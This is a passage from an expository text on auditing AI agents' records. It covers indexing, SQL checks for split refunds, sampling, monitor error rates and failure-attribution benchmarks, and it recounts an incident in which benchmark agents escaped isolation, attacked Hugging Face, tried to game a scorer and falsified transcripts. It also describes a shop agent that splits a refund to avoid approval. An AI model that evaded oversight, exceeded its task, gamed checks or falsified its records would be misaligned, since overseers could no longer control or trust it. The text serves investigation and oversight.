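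If the recorded reasoning for Wednesday also contains the line about splitting the payment, the owner can fairly call the second refund a knowing violation. Without that line, the reruns show only what this agent tends to do when approval is slow. If she rents a closed model, she should mark the internal readout "not tested" so that nobody later mistakes the empty column for a low score.

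## Indexing and searching the records of many agents

Close reading and reruns are practical once the owner knows which refund to examine, but an organisation whose agents produce 100,000 records a month first has to find it. An index lets a reviewer find and connect records by a key, such as a complaint number or an agent's name.

### Departures that lie between records

Agents' records can all be accurate and yet reveal a departure from the principal's intent only when read together. This happens because delegation separates an instruction from its effect. For example, a coordinator's order to avoid sign-offs may appear only in its own record, while the resulting payments appear only in the refund agent's record.

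*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a failed run of this kind. A program correctly reported that Braintree and Honolulu are the farthest apart of the US presidents' birthplaces. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error went into the final answer. A reviewer can find the error only by comparing what that agent received with what it wrote.

Splitting a task spreads a sum or a risk over several records, as with the two payments of $170. Those payments would have been even harder to notice if two agents had each made one.

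Rules can also change while work is under way. For example, the owner might lower her approval threshold from $400 to $200 on Tuesday evening, but the coordinator might hand out Wednesday's tasks with the old figure. An agent that made a $340 payment would then accurately record that it had followed the rule it received. To see the problem, a reviewer would need to know when the threshold changed.

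### Architecture decision records

Software teams had a smaller version of this problem long before they had agents. Michael Nygard's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (Cognitect, 2011) proposed the architecture decision record, a text of one or two pages about one significant design choice. According to *Architecture Decision Record*, an entry on Martin Fowler's website, Nygard coined the term but didn't originate the idea of a decision log.

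Each record has a title, the context, the decision, its status and its consequences. Nygard worried that newcomers who didn't know the reasons for a puzzling choice could only blindly accept it or blindly change it. Two of his filing rules matter most for an index. Records are numbered sequentially, and numbers are never reused. When a team reverses a decision, it keeps the old record, marks it as superseded and adds a reference to the replacement.

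A reviewer needs the log to keep old decisions and link them to the ones that replaced them. Suppose an owner let her agents offer store credit on Monday and withdrew the permission on Tuesday. If her log overwrites Monday's decision, the credits that agents issued on Monday look unauthorised. If it keeps both decisions but doesn't link them, credits issued on Wednesday look authorised to a reviewer who finds only Monday's decision.

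Nygard had only slight evidence for the format, the good opinions of six to ten developers after about three months. The format also leaves out much of what the shop needs. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, notes that it has no place to record the person or rule behind a decision, the decision's scope, what it leaves unproven, or how somebody could challenge it. A software team can often manage without these details because it records its own choices and can revisit them. In the shop, agents act on somebody else's approval, so the record has to include the limits of that approval.

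A reader may want to use a record to explain a decision, see its limits, repeat it or challenge it, and Brandes derives ten questions from these uses. They include obvious ones, such as who decided and under which rule, and ones that are easy to forget, such as why the matter wasn't already settled and what must stay true for the decision to hold. An approval of $340, for example, might depend on the customer returning the goods.

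Software can check only part of this. Brandes made 164 defective variants of three invented records, each with one fault. An ordinary format check rejected all 51 variants that lacked a required section and none of the other 113. It also accepted a record in which the claim, rule, scope, limits and route of challenge were all blank. Brandes chose the faults, so these figures illustrate the weakness but don't show how common it is. A search for a particular rule will never return a record whose rule field is blank, so the software that files records should reject blank fields or fill them with "unknown", which a reviewer can search for.

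Checks of this kind do not detect false entries. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them, when the records were kept for accountability.

### Linking a decision to the action

A decision recorded in a separate file can become outdated when somebody changes what it describes. *Lore* (Stetsenko, 2026) proposes storing the decision with the change itself. In Git, a tool for tracking changes to code, each saved change is called a commit and has a message attached. Lore adds labelled lines to that message for constraints, rejected alternatives, confidence, instructions to later programmers, anything left untested, and related commits. Because the message is part of the commit, the record stays with the code it explains. A programmer or agent that looks up a file's history also gets the decisions.

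The reasons can still become outdated even while the message matches the code. For example, a message may record that the login service has no way to check a token, and the service may gain one a month later. Lore therefore includes a command to list constraints that may have expired. Stetsenko hasn't tested the design but suggests comparing two teams on the same project over six months. The shop could easily apply the same principle by having its payment software enter the authorising decision's number in each payment record.

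In *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI*, Barba (2026) proposes having agents draft decision records for researchers to verify, and keeping these records instead of the transcripts of long sessions, much of which may be dead ends. This is sensible for research software, where the aim is to keep code understandable, but it would be a mistake for an organisation that may have to investigate its agents, because a transcript can contain a line such as "one payment would need approval, so split it", which an agent is unlikely to copy into a decision record.

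Logs should also link technical events to the people who allowed them. Ojewale and colleagues give approvals, waivers and attestations their own entries, with reasons and scope, beside the entries for model versions, settings and deployments. In one of their hypothetical cases, a bank's assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank must find out which version of the model was live, which instructions it had, who approved them and whether anyone had made an emergency change. In many organisations that information is scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and emails. If the deployment entry cites the approval's identifier, a reviewer can trace the complaint to the model version and then to the approval.

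In another of their cases, a health system notices several delayed follow-ups after abnormal test results. Clinicians had used the same note-writing assistant in many of these visits. Indexing the records by the assistant's version would show whether the delays began with a particular update, which can't be determined from any single patient's record.

Ojewale and colleagues want such identifiers to work across organisations, because one firm may train a model, another adapt it and a third deploy it. Whether they can depends on who governs the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes agents under one organisation, agents of several organisations under agreed rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no central authority. The shop owner controls all her agents, so she can impose one set of keys. Organisations in a shared marketplace would have to write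 the keys into their agreement. On the open internet, each organisation can index only its own side of an exchange.

### Records written afterwards

If nobody recorded a decision, a language model could write the record later from surviving text. In *GADR*, da Silva and Gama (2026) tried this on transcripts of five software design meetings, four by student teams and one by senior researchers. Their program uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract a list of decisions, criticise that list, and write records in Nygard's format.

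Four experienced architects listed 23 decisions in the transcripts. The program's 17 records covered about 18 of them. The architects also missed some decisions that the program recorded and the transcripts supported.

The program sometimes recorded a tentative idea as an accepted decision. For an online game, it also wrote that the network had to support 500 simultaneous connections and more than 5,000 daily users, although nobody at the meeting had mentioned either figure. The program had retrieved both as background from the records of an unrelated project.

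A record with the wrong status can mislead every later search, whereas a missing record leaves a gap that a reviewer may notice. If the owner had once wondered aloud whether agents could handle refunds of up to $500 themselves, and a program filed this as an accepted decision, the $340 refund would look authorised. Late records therefore need a label, the time of writing and a link to the passage they rely on, and nobody should treat them as authority until a person has confirmed them. Brandes similarly argues that a reader can't tell an accurate late record from a rationalisation, and proposes a check that flags any record made more than 24 hours after the decision.

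### Building the index

The index can be a table, separate from the log, with one row per action or decision. Software can rebuild it from the log at any time, so a mistake in the index doesn't damage the evidence. The builder adds the keys one at a time. The values below are for the shop's second refund.

| Step | Key | Value | What a reviewer can find with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stable identifier | 1047 | This record, from any other record that cites it |
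| 2 | Principal | Shop owner | Everything that agents did on her behalf |
| 3 | Rule and version | Refund rule A, version 2 | Actions under a version that was no longer in force |
| 4 | Delegating agent | Coordinator, task 88 | The instruction that led to the payment |
| 5 | Resource affected | Complaint 57, customer C-118 | Everything that happened to one complaint or customer |
| 6 | Outcome | Paid | Refusals, failures and reversals |
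| 7 | Conflict | Entry 19 | What the conflict log contains about this choice |
| 8 | Superseded or reversed decision | None | Permissions that had lapsed, and payments that somebody later took back |

Most of these keys are easy to misuse. The rule's version is useful only with a list of the dates when each version was in force. The software that passes a task from one agent to another should record the delegating agent, because the receiving agent may not know who assigned the work. It needs to record only the immediate delegator, since a reviewer can follow the chain upwards from there. The complaint number should come from the complaints software, not from the agent. Outcomes need a short fixed list of values, including "refused", or agents will describe the same result differently. If the conflict key is empty, a conflict may still have occurred without anyone logging it.

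The last key needs a small change to Nygard's practice of marking the old record as superseded, because editing an old entry in a hash-chained log breaks the chain. The new entry should instead name the decision it replaces, and the index software can then record the link from the old entry to the new one.

With these keys, complaint 57 has three rows about money:

| id | time | agent | complaint | action | amount | outcome |
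|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1041 | Wed 14:01 | refunds-2 | 57 | refund | 340 | refused |
| 1042 | Wed 14:02 | refunds-2 | 57 | refund | 170 | paid |
| 1047 | Wed 14:09 | refunds-2 | 57 | refund | 170 | paid |

The following query, in the database language SQL, joins the two payments:

```sql
SELECT a.id AS first_id, b.id AS second_id,
       a.complaint, a.amount + b.amount AS total
FROM records AS a
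JOIN records AS b
  ON a.complaint = b.complaint AND a.id < b.id
WHERE a.action = 'refund' AND b.action = 'refund'
  AND a.outcome = 'paid' AND b.outcome = 'paid'
  AND a.amount <= 200 AND b.amount <= 200
  AND a.amount + b.amount > 200;
```

The query takes each paid refund and looks for a later one on the same complaint, keeping pairs in which each payment is within the limit but the sum is not. The result is one line with records 1042 and 1047, complaint 57 and a total of $340. The query has no condition on the agent, so it would also find the pair if two agents had made the payments.

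It would miss three payments of $100, because any two of them add up to exactly $200. For a regular check, it is better to add up all the refunds on each complaint:

```sql
SELECT complaint, SUM(amount) AS total
FROM records
WHERE action = 'refund' AND outcome = 'paid'
GROUP BY complaint
HAVING SUM(amount) > 200;
```

This search also returns large refunds that the owner approved, so the reviewer has to compare the results with the owner's approvals. A third search, for everything on complaint 57, returns the refused request for the same $340.

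### Following files between agents

Transect, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, arranges a long transcript on a timeline and links each label to its source. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) applied it to a run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a machine-learning paper. The agent launched sub-agents 79 times, and delegated work accounted for 89% of the run's 13 million tokens, so someone who read only the main agent's output would have missed most of what happened.

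The researchers used shared files to trace work from one agent to another. A program that used no language model matched each recorded access to a shared file with an earlier write by a different session. It found 922 matches across 131 sessions, and 346 of these linked one sub-agent to another. Two thirds involved the manuscript folder, which suggests that a reviewer should begin there.

A match shows only that a session opened a file after another session had written to it. The session that opened the file may not have used the contents. Fixed rules and a language model then sorted the accesses by purpose, but the purpose of 558 of the 922 remained unclear. The program also missed some exchanges because it read only some of the commands and none of the direct messages between agents.

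### Fixed queries and random samples

Fixed queries take few resources to run, and anyone can repeat them. They work well for departures that somebody has anticipated. Keyword searches are less reliable. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which agents scored unexpectedly badly. Reading a few transcripts showed that some had declined to carry out key steps, often calling them too dangerous. But the models worded their refusals differently, and some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword, so a search for "I can't help" would have missed them.

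Random samples can reveal departures that nobody expected, but they have to be large. If a share *p* of records contains a departure, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance,

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

At a rate of 0.1%, this gives 2,995 records, which take about 100 hours to read at two minutes each. The calculation assumes that the reader recognises every departure. If the reader misses half, the sample has to be twice as large.

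A reviewer who samples single records will never recognise the split refund, however many she reads, because each payment looks correct alone. She should sample complaints instead and read every record with the same complaint number, so she needs the index even for random checks.

The same formula limits what a sample with no errors can prove. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) checked a program's labels for faulty tool calls against a person's judgement. The program raised no false flags in 21 clean cases, but that is consistent with a true false-flag rate of up to about 13%. It also caught only 3 of the 6 problematic cases, so the paper treats its labels as a rough indication at most.

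### Model readers and false flags

A language model can read every record, but rare departures make its flags hard to use. Take 100,000 records, of which 100 contain a departure, and a model that catches 90% of the departures and wrongly flags 1% of the other records:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No departure | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

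Only 8% of the flags are correct, so a flag alone does not establish a departure. The model is still very useful, because a person can read the 1,089 flagged records in about 36 hours and find 90 departures, whereas 1,089 random records would contain about one.

Lowering the false-flag rate helps much more than raising the catch rate. If the model wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless records, there would be about 100 false flags, and nearly half of all flags would be correct. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% would find only ten more departures. FaithDetector's alarms were correct 91% of the time, but it checked coding reports, where unfaithful claims are far more common than one in a thousand.

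A second model could recheck the flagged records. If its errors were unrelated to the first model's, 81 departures and about 10 false flags would remain. In practice, two models are likely to misjudge some of the same records, and the overlap is likely to be greater if one model reads the records twice. The ten departures the first model missed are very hard to find. A reviewer would have to read about a quarter of the unflagged records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

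Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, reach a similar conclusion from simulated airline and retail service. They looked for silent failures, in which an agent stops before finishing, raises no error and closes with a fluent reply. Their best single detector, which measured how far the agent's internal states were from those in successful runs, scored an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.716 for counting the steps. When they used a Mistral model to judge whether each run had succeeded, it labeled 99% of the runs failures, and its confidence ranked them no better than chance. The main setting allows the detector to flag 10% of good runs, which would mean almost 10,000 false flags in the example above. They recommend using such a monitor to decide which runs a person reads first.

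Before using a model to label a large collection, an organisation should set the standard the model must meet. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) did this for 17,930 turns of conversation. Two people coded 200 turns, and the researchers accepted a model for a label only if it agreed with the human answers almost as well as the two people agreed with each other. They fixed that rule before looking at any scores. One mid-priced model qualified for ten of the twelve labels, and a more capable model qualified for the other two. A sample of 200 is enough to compare judgements about common features, but if departures occur in 0.1% of turns, it would probably contain none. The organisation would have to add known or staged departures to measure how many the model catches.

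Having the same model read the records again doesn't replace that comparison. In the case that Pilditch and colleagues examined, five readings by one model agreed on the label for 82% of the main agent's outputs. The model labelled only 2 of the 580 outputs as forming a hypothesis. The agent may have formed few hypotheses, or the model may have overlooked them because it could give each output only one main label. Pilditch and colleagues therefore call a missing label weak evidence that the behaviour was absent.

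### Finding the responsible agent and step

Once a reviewer knows a task failed, software can be used to look for the agent and step that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the first benchmark for this, Who&When, with logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Agent accuracy is the share of cases in which a tool identifies the right agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it identifies the right step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that agent accuracy is the coarser measure, since one agent may act many times in a run. The step accuracies first reported on the benchmark's two parts were only 25.5% and 8.8%.

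Part of the difficulty came from the logs, which contained what agents wrote but not what they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that at least 21% of the Who&When failures can't be reliably attributed from such logs. They collected 220 failures with full records, including each agent's input, its instructions and the design of the system. With these records, their standard method found the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Letting the tool rerun parts of the task raised step accuracy only to 33.3%. The standard method's step accuracy fell to 19% without the inputs, and to 17% without the instructions and system design as well, which is another reason to store what each agent received at each step.

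These figures come from tests that gave the tool the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, step accuracy was 26.1%. The models were from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. But experts disagreed about which step was faulty when they first labelled the cases independently, so a tool's findings can't be much more certain than the labels they are checked against.

Guo and colleagues improved step accuracy by examining how each agent used the information it received. Their method estimates which earlier steps a decision relied on, then checks whether the agent used them faithfully, repeated an existing error or introduced a new one. On 1,228 failed runs, it scored 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points higher than the same model did when given the whole run at once. Linking the steps gave mixed results by itself, but checking the handoffs helped in all four sets of runs where the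 researchers tested it separately. Index links can therefore show a reviewer which handoffs to read, but the reviewer still has to read them.

High scores on these benchmarks need careful interpretation. In the tests by Naagarajan and Streif, a rule that always picks the last step was right in 67% to 96% of cases. It did well because most of the failed agents had given up, and by convention the label for such a run goes near the end. Only 66 of 596 failures had a step after which a rerun confirmed that success was impossible, and on those the rule did little better than chance.

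Some benchmarks insert errors deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) describes the largest, Who&When Pro, as 12,326 failed runs, each made by adding an error to a successful run and kept only if the outcome changed. This makes the cause of each failure known, but the insertion can leave traces that reveal the faulty step. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) studied 311 of these runs from a text-game agent. A simple word-based classifier that looked at each step separately found the faulty one every time, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 scored between 56% and 59%. The agent's written reasoning in these runs also stopped at the inserted error. Models trained on the runs scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps.

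On another benchmark, which mixes inserted and natural errors, a word-based classifier found 65.7% of the inserted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The two tied overall, so a buyer comparing only total scores would miss that GPT-4.1 was better at finding natural errors.

All these tests start from a failed task. The refund agent's task succeeded, since the customer received her $340 and the agent closed the complaint, so an attribution tool would have nothing to explain until somebody recognised the departure. Even then, the tool might show the owner what to repair without explaining why the agent asked for the money in two parts. Chen and colleagues, for example, blame the step at which a component that was supposed to catch an error failed to do so. By that standard, if the payment software was supposed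 to check totals, the decisive step was its approval at 14:09.

### What an index hides

A search of an index misses whatever its keys do not cover. If the agent had given the customer $340 in store credit, neither refund query would have returned it. If the complaints software had assigned two numbers to one grievance, a search by complaint would have missed a payment of $170 on each, though a search by customer would have found them. If agents had sent 400 curt replies to meet the Friday deadline, no search would have singled them out, because every row would have had a valid rule, resource and outcome, and no key describes the tone of a letter.

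The owner can look for missing keys by drawing some of her random samples from the transcripts instead of the index. When she finds a departure that no query returned, she can ask which key would have found it. For store credit, that key would be the total value given to a customer in any form. She can add the key to new records and have software fill it in for old ones, labeled as a late entry.

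## Reconstructing an incident from stored records

An index helps a reviewer whose records are already in order, but after a serious incident, records may be scattered, incomplete or altered, and nobody yet knows which questions to ask. The investigator should first copy and protect the records, then agree on the period and questions to cover, rebuild the order of events, and sort and sample the material. The investigator should test explanations only after these steps, because a theory about motive based on a third of the transcripts may turn out to be wrong when the rest arrive. The final report should also state which questions can't be answered from the records.

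An attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 tested each of these steps. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of security tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. But about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

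Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for severe risks, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI.

### How the attack came to light

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. According to OpenAI's August technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's systems, but nobody yet connected it to the intrusion.

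An alert started the investigation, but identifying the attacker required records from both companies. OpenAI's responders made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from an outside storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

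OpenAI had received earlier warnings. Agents had been leaving one another messages since 12 May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around 26 May. On 27 June another alert led staff to an ExploitGym run and its improvised message board, but the on-call responders advised that the run could continue. After an outage on 4 July, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator access to the package store. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

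OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't realised how significant the messages were. Ten weeks passed between the first message and the day OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, so a lack of records wasn't the main problem. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. It also says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The outside investigators didn't assess that claim, because their remit didn't cover how well safeguards work.

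### Preserving records before cleaning up

Repairing a system can destroy evidence in it. When OpenAI took the package store offline on 5 July, it preserved the old storage, and the replacement started empty. But Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the replacement and none of the messages that agents exchanged between 26 June and 6 July, so their account of those days depends largely on what OpenAI told them.

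OpenAI copied the main message board on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. By then agents had obtained administrator permissions on the system that ran the board, so they could have deleted or edited older messages. The investigators found attempts to do this but none that succeeded, and they consider a material change unlikely. If an outside party had kept a daily count and hash of the messages, the investigators could have checked whether any had been altered or removed.

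An internal research model powered about 95% of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model as a sensible precaution, but this prevented the investigators from testing their explanations with reruns.

### Agreeing on the period and the questions

On 29 July the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of actions, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. It is a fair one, because the benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

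OpenAI set the period for the investigation as 26 June to 13 July. Fortune (2026) gave it as 7 to 13 July, when almost all of the data originated. The investigation's terms excluded the May messages, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's handling of the incident. These limits helped the investigators publish within a month. They also mean the only detailed explanation of why the June alert didn't stop the tests comes from OpenAI.

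### Finding out how much was missing

By the end of the first visit, the investigators had about 280 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. To test how complete the set was, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the message board and looked in the set for the agents that had written them. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those to agents in the set. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 such messages and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

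For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule and supplied the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board's location, bringing the total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to an agent. They found no author for the last one. If 5% of all messages had come from agents outside the set, a sample of 100 would contain at most one such message only about 4% of the time. This result supports the conclusion that the set includes the agents behind at least 95% of the messages.

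The transcripts had gaps because some ended early and an agent's container, the closed environment it worked in, sometimes reset and lost its recent history. The investigators estimate that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The additional transcripts changed the findings. After the second visit, the investigators were still unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was, and they hadn't yet discovered that agents had falsified parts of the transcripts. Their test is easy to copy because it needs only a second record of the same events, such as the shop's bank statement.

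### Rebuilding the timeline

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them within the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by running a command that displays the clock. They estimated the times in between by assuming that every message took equally long:

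$$t_i=t_a+\frac{i-a}{b-a}\,(t_b-t_a)$$

Here *a* and *b* are the positions of two messages with known times, and *i* is the position of a message between them. If message 100 came at 14:00 and message 150 at 14:10, the estimate for message 120 is 14:04. The estimate will be wrong if one of the actions between messages 100 and 150 was a download that took eight minutes.

To measure the error, the investigators hid known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. These figures overstate the method's accuracy because known times tend to occur close together, so the test barely measures the error in long stretches without one. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions. The times that agents had seen were correct to within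 seconds, and the estimates between them to within a few minutes.

OpenAI's own list of events offers another comparison:

| Event | Wijk and colleagues (UTC) | OpenAI (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent finds working Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, about 09:40 | 10 July, 09:41 |
| Agent first reads files from a Hugging Face server | 11 July, about 04:40 | 11 July, 04:38 |
| Agent first runs commands on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, about 16:00 | 11 July, 16:07 |

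The two accounts agree well on the times, although they aren't fully independent because OpenAI drew on the outside investigation for its report. For the first event, Wijk and colleagues describe two working credentials, but OpenAI counts 14.

An error of a few minutes doesn't matter in an attack that lasted days, but it could change the conclusion about the split refund, where the refusal came only a minute before the first payment. If a reconstruction put the payment first, the refusal would no longer explain why the agent split the refund. Storing a time with every action takes far less work than estimating it later.

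### Sorting 1.2 million entries

The copy of the message board had about 1.2 million entries that followed the agents' naming convention. Most were fragments of files that agents had cut into hundreds or thousands of pieces, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how much the agents communicated. The investigators wrote pattern-matching rules to reassemble the files and to sort the remaining messages, mainly by their opening word. For example, they counted a message that began with "ASK" as a question.

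| Category | Number, 7–13 July |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 messages |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 messages |
| Results | 6,716 messages |
| Coordination, such as "hold" or "veto" | 3,810 messages |
| Automated logs | 3,115 messages |
| Files | 5,161 files, in 972,978 entries |
| Uncategorised | 75,169 entries |

The five kinds of message total about 70,300, but elsewhere the report counts about 63,000 messages that weren't files. Either figure fits the headline of more than 70,000 messages and files, once the files and some uncategorised entries are included. The exact numbers depend on the rules, and the investigators couldn't check every rule in detail.

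Opening words show what kind of message an agent sent but not which project it belonged to, so the investigators needed the context in the transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol picked out and summarised the most important messages that each agent wrote and read in each stretch of a transcript. Software then matched writers with readers, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted the messages into 56 kinds of work. Terra often confused attempts to deceive the automated scorer with attempts to tamper with transcripts, so the investigators sensibly merged those two groups rather than publish separate figures they didn't trust.

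They also had GPT-5.6 Sol read all the transcripts and look for twelve kinds of behaviour. The figure of about 700 attackers comes from one of these searches. In another, the model looked for agents that tried to warn a human about the cheating or the attack. It found between three and six that briefly considered it and none that did.

### What Hugging Face could see from its side

Hugging Face reconstructed the attack without access to OpenAI's transcripts. According to the account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), it recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, using logs from an outside machine that the agents had worked from. Reading them all at one a minute would take about 37 eight-hour working days. Hugging Face grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters, which would take about 13 working days to read at the same pace.

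Fortune (2026) reported in July that most of the actions failed. An investigator still needs the records of these failures, because a series of them may show what an agent was looking for. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, pointed out that every destructive command the agents sent to the company's cloud services was only a request for a simulation. This is good evidence that the agents were avoiding destruction, but OpenAI reports that they did alter a private code repository.

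Hugging Face says it used AI for much of its analysis, but The Record reports that the safety filters of leading models blocked some of this work. The filters evidently couldn't distinguish an investigator studying an attack from someone planning one. Wijk and colleagues ran into similar filters until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters. Organisations that expect to need a model for such an investigation should arrange suitable access in advance.

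Hugging Face inferred from the actions it could see that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their tests. This was reasonable, and Hugging Face presented it as an inference, but the agents' recorded reasoning suggests a different main motive.

### Inferring what the agents wanted

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags for their tasks. They didn't submit them straight away, because they had read the benchmark's research paper and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts for whether they had used the specified flaw. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents hoped that Hugging Face's systems would contain information about how the scorer worked. Many were also confident that their tasks were impossible, which would mean there was no legitimate solution to steal.

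The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI hadn't set up any check of the transcripts, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags. A reviewer who knew only how the test really worked might find the attack pointless, and would need the record of what the agents had read and believed to understand it.

To find out how common each motive was, the investigators took the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and had AI models label the reasons in their transcripts. An agent could have several:

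| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A reset of the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have had both of the first two reasons, so Hugging Face was at least partly right. The models labelled understanding the scorer as the primary motive in about 60% of cases, and finding solutions or transcripts in about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and agents that joined in the busiest hour may have had different reasons from those that started the attack. Understanding the scorer is therefore the most probable main motive, but the evidence doesn't establish it.

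The evidence that agents knew they were exceeding their task is stronger. Their instructions limited them to the specified flaw. One agent wrote that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" and then carried on because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Another refused a colleague's request to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering, or manipulating a person to gain access. Both agents had some understanding of the limits on their work.

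The systematic check of what agents understood covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, and in none of them did an agent conclude that the attack was part of its task. Even with a sample of 30, up to about 10% of the agents could have believed this without one appearing in the sample. The records show that many of the 700 agents knowingly exceeded their task, but not that all of them did. Both findings are about what the agents wrote, and recorded reasoning can leave out what drove an action.

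### Falsified transcripts

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had deliberately falsified the record of actions or results in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests. The search missed some falsifications that the investigators already knew about, and more skilful ones would be harder to detect. The true share is therefore probably higher, and nobody can treat the other transcripts as verified.

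The agents aimed to mislead the scorer they imagined, and the investigators found very little reasoning about deceiving people. But whoever the intended target is, a transcript isn't an independent event log if the agent can influence what enters it. When a finding depends on a particular command or result, the investigator should look for it in a record the agent couldn't reach, such as another company's server log.

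Findings that rest on many transcripts are less affected by problems in a few of them. Small tests in 7% of the transcripts couldn't explain why 97 of 100 agents showed an interest in the scorer. The agents also showed no interest in altering their recorded reasoning, and several described a successful falsification as soon as they had carried it out. A future agent may be less open about falsification, particularly if it expects someone to read its reasoning.

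### Using a model to investigate its own conduct

The transcripts were far too long to read by hand, and many ran to millions of tokens. The investigators used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI to analyze them with models, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Deciding which parts of that analysis to believe then became the hard part.

One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

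GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but they doubt they would have caught it if it had. They think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, although nobody could have read the material by hand in six days. A second reading by another developer's model would have been a valuable check. OpenAI might not want to send its transcripts to a competitor, but it could run an open-weight model on its own machines.

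### Access and independence

METR had already argued that AI companies should keep track of such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access that METR wants those researchers to have. The investigators at OpenAI received part of it:

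| Access that METR asks for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main research model |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, after three visits |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, as causes in training were out of scope |

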